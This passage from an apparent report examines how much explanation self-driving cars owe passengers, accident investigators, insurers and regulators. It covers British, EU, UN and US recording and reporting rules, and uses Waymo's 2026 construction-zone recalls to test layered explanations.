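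Detailed explanations also take attention, though how much depends on the way a car presents them. Omeiza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and helped drivers take over by showing how uncertain the automation was. Ten percentages on a dashboard may have the opposite effect. Kenny's test car carried a support engineer and a researcher as well as the safety driver, so its road tests don't show how well someone driving alone could follow the concepts and the traffic at the same time.

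## How much detail do investigators and regulators need?

An accident investigator can spend months studying a few seconds of driving and doesn't have to watch traffic while reading an explanation. Zheng and colleagues call it crucial that people can interpret every action a car takes, because someone may later have to assign blame. How much detail this requires depends on the kind of blame being assigned.

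### Liability, accountability and cause

Sometimes investigators and regulators need only a single fact. In Great Britain, a company called the Authorised Self-Driving Entity is responsible for how an approved car drives itself. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research company TRL, gives the example of a record confirming that the automated system was in control at the time of an incident. The record establishes that this company, not the person on board, is legally liable, even if nobody knows why the car did what it did.

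Omeiza and colleagues use "accountability" to mean more than liability, which is legal or financial responsibility. Accountability also requires someone to explain the action to a person who is entitled to ask. It includes being able to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it didn't. In the Molly case, several companies may have built the modules involved, which can leave gaps where no one is clearly responsible.

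*2.8 Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, describes building such explanations from road rules, observations and actions. The University of York publishes it as guidance from the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project. The software arranges the rules, observations and actions in a tree, and different routes through the tree produce different explanations. For the cyclist, the rule might be to give way, the observation a bicycle 30 meters ahead, and the action a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared. If the car had hit the cyclist, an investigator could check whether the observation was missing or the action broke the rule. To learn why the observation was missing, they would still need an engineer and much more data.

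Omeiza and colleagues sort readers into three classes: end-users, technical staff, and a group that includes regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The members of that last class ask quite different questions.

| Reader | Main question | What an adequate answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | What will the car do? | An accurate sentence with its most important exception |
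| Engineer | Which part should I change? | Messages between modules, settings, and a way to rerun the software |
| Accident investigator | Why did this happen? | Original records of the event, the software version and the road rules that applied |
| Insurer | Who has to pay? | Who or what was driving, and sometimes whose component failed |
| Regulator | Will it happen again? | How the whole fleet behaves in such situations, and evidence that a repair works |

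An investigator can manage with an explanation that covers less of the car's behavior than an engineer needs, but a small inaccuracy about the crash could put the blame on the wrong company. Zheng's demand that every action be interpretable seems excessive for investigating a single crash. But nobody knows in advance which action will come before a crash, so the car has to keep enough data to reconstruct any of them.

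### A duty to record is not a duty to explain

The York guidance quotes a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that companies should store the key data from before, during and after an accident. As of December 2026, the law is much firmer about storing data than about explaining decisions.

The broadest new rules come from the United Nations, whose forum for vehicle regulations approved a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The regulation is not yet in force, although several headlines called it adopted. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027. Countries that object will not be bound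 by it.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, monitor their cars on the road, and fit a data storage system that records safety-relevant data. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on these duties and on a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Omeiza and Kunze would class it as a process-based explanation, because it covers how a company designed and managed the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular action.

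The storage system is meant to provide data that investigators can use "to establish the cause of any crash", according to the UN framework document quoted in Doherty (2021). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two kinds of record. One is time-stamped events, such as when someone switched the automated driving system on or when it left the conditions it was designed for. The other is a continuous recording of the car's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. A correction to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

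These records help an investigator find the cause but don't identify it on their own. A camera image can prove that a cyclist was visible, but not that the software detected the cyclist, assigned the label BICYCLE or used that label to plan a stop. An end-to-end network may not produce a label to store.

Engineers and manufacturers also disagree about how much data to keep. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineers' association, found no evidence that recording more than 5 seconds before an event would change any crash analysis. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would raise costs.

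### British, European and American rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It provides for inspectors who can enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to hand over information after an incident. A company can also commit an offense by giving false safety information or withholding it. These powers would get an investigator much closer to an engineer's level of detail than a data recorder does. But the inspectors' role is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. This weakens Zheng's argument, since the British officials with the best claim to a deep explanation do not assign blame. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

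In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It is in force, as updated in March 2026. The AI Act applies to these vehicles only indirectly. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Article 2 exempts type-approved vehicles from most of these requirements, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes further vehicle rules. The individual right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't cover driving a car, because it applies only to a list of uses such as credit scoring.

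Omeiza and colleagues place more hope in the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. They argue that self-driving cars should not be exempt, because their data can reveal where passengers go and when. But that law concerns decisions based on personal data, so it fits a company's use of someone's travel history better than it fits a decision to brake.

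In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, under a standing order amended in 2025. The reports give facts about the crash and a short narrative. The order does not cover dangerous mistakes that don't result in a crash. Recall rules can still apply to those mistakes, and they come closer to requiring an explanation, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy.

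### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall report in June 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognize closure signs on the ramps and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

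Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Failing to recognize the zone would be a perception fault, while recognizing it but treating another hazard as worse would be a planning fault. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which applied to each of the seven Bay Area cars, or what the other hazards were. The form's separate field for the cause is also empty, both here and in the version NHTSA received on June 17. A reader can't predict from this whether a Waymo car would enter a closed lane on an otherwise quiet freeway.

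Waymo's engineers presumably knew more than the filing contains. Two of the company's safety committees had reviewed the events, and Waymo owns all the cars, so the explanation and the evidence came from the same company. The filing does not list the logs they used. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from an earlier recall, is more precise about a single event. In it, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo had found this event through field monitoring.

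The remedy for the construction zones addressed both possible causes. New software improved recognition of the zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo started returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 all its driverless cars had the update. But there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to the new recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

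Those eleven incidents test the explanation in Gilpin's sense. If the two causes had been the only ones and the update had corrected them, the cars should have stayed out. Either the explanation left something out or the repair was too weak, and we can't tell which from the count. The count also doesn't prove that the update was useless, because that would require comparing incidents per freeway trip before and after it.

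California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in an order of November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). One car had also appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. The record of incidents was enough for the department to explain its decision. To have the order lifted, Waymo has to demonstrate that it has corrected the problem. That claim covers situations that haven't happened yet, so the department will need a much more complete account than it needed to impose the ban.

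Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo still had no final repair at the end of the month.

The case also shows a weakness of short recordings. TRL's list of triggers includes collisions, severe system failures and the system giving up control. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may set off none of them. Even if one of the Phoenix cars had crashed while traveling at 30 meters per second, 7 seconds of images would have covered only the last 210 meters. If the crash had come a minute after the car passed the closure sign, the sign would have been 1.8 kilometers back. SAE's 5 seconds may be enough to reconstruct an impact, but can easily miss the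 mistake that caused it. Waymo could review its incidents only because it keeps more data than a collision recorder would.

### Short first, with detail on request

Since readers need different amounts of detail, a natural solution is to give a short explanation first and more to anyone who asks. Gilpin and colleagues recommend much the same. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* also separates explanations for users from technical ones and concludes that a system often needs both. It cites a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies call for an explanation, but saw less need for one in ordinary driving. A car could therefore explain little on a normal trip and offer more after a near-crash or emergency.

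The Waymo recall already has layers of this kind. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) begins its description of the problem by stating that the software may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. The filing adds possible causes and a chronology, and the company's own records are a further layer. The letter is enough for a driver who wants to know whether to keep clear of a Waymo near roadworks, but an investigator needs more detail than even the filing provides.

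The objection to layered explanations is that most people will read only the first layer and act on it. Someone who reads "I braked for a cyclist" has no reason to ask about motorcycles, and detail on request helps only readers who already suspect that something is missing. The short layer could mention motorcycles, but a car has far more exceptions than a dashboard can show. Designers would have to test the short layer on readers who have seen nothing else to find out which omissions lead to the most dangerous wrong predictions.

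The layers of an explanation can also contradict each other. If a separate network generates the short top layer, a passenger and an investigator may get different explanations of the same stop. Herman advises deriving the short layer from the accurate one, which would prevent this if the car also stores the text it displayed. An investigator could then check what the passenger had been led to expect.

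On balance, layered explanations suit investigators and regulators better than passengers. Investigators and regulators expect a summary to leave things out, and some can compel a company to produce the rest. This works only if the company still has the detailed records when they ask, so the storage costs that suppliers complain about can affect how much can be explained later. If a company keeps only a summary and 14 seconds of images, investigators can't get any more detail than those contain.
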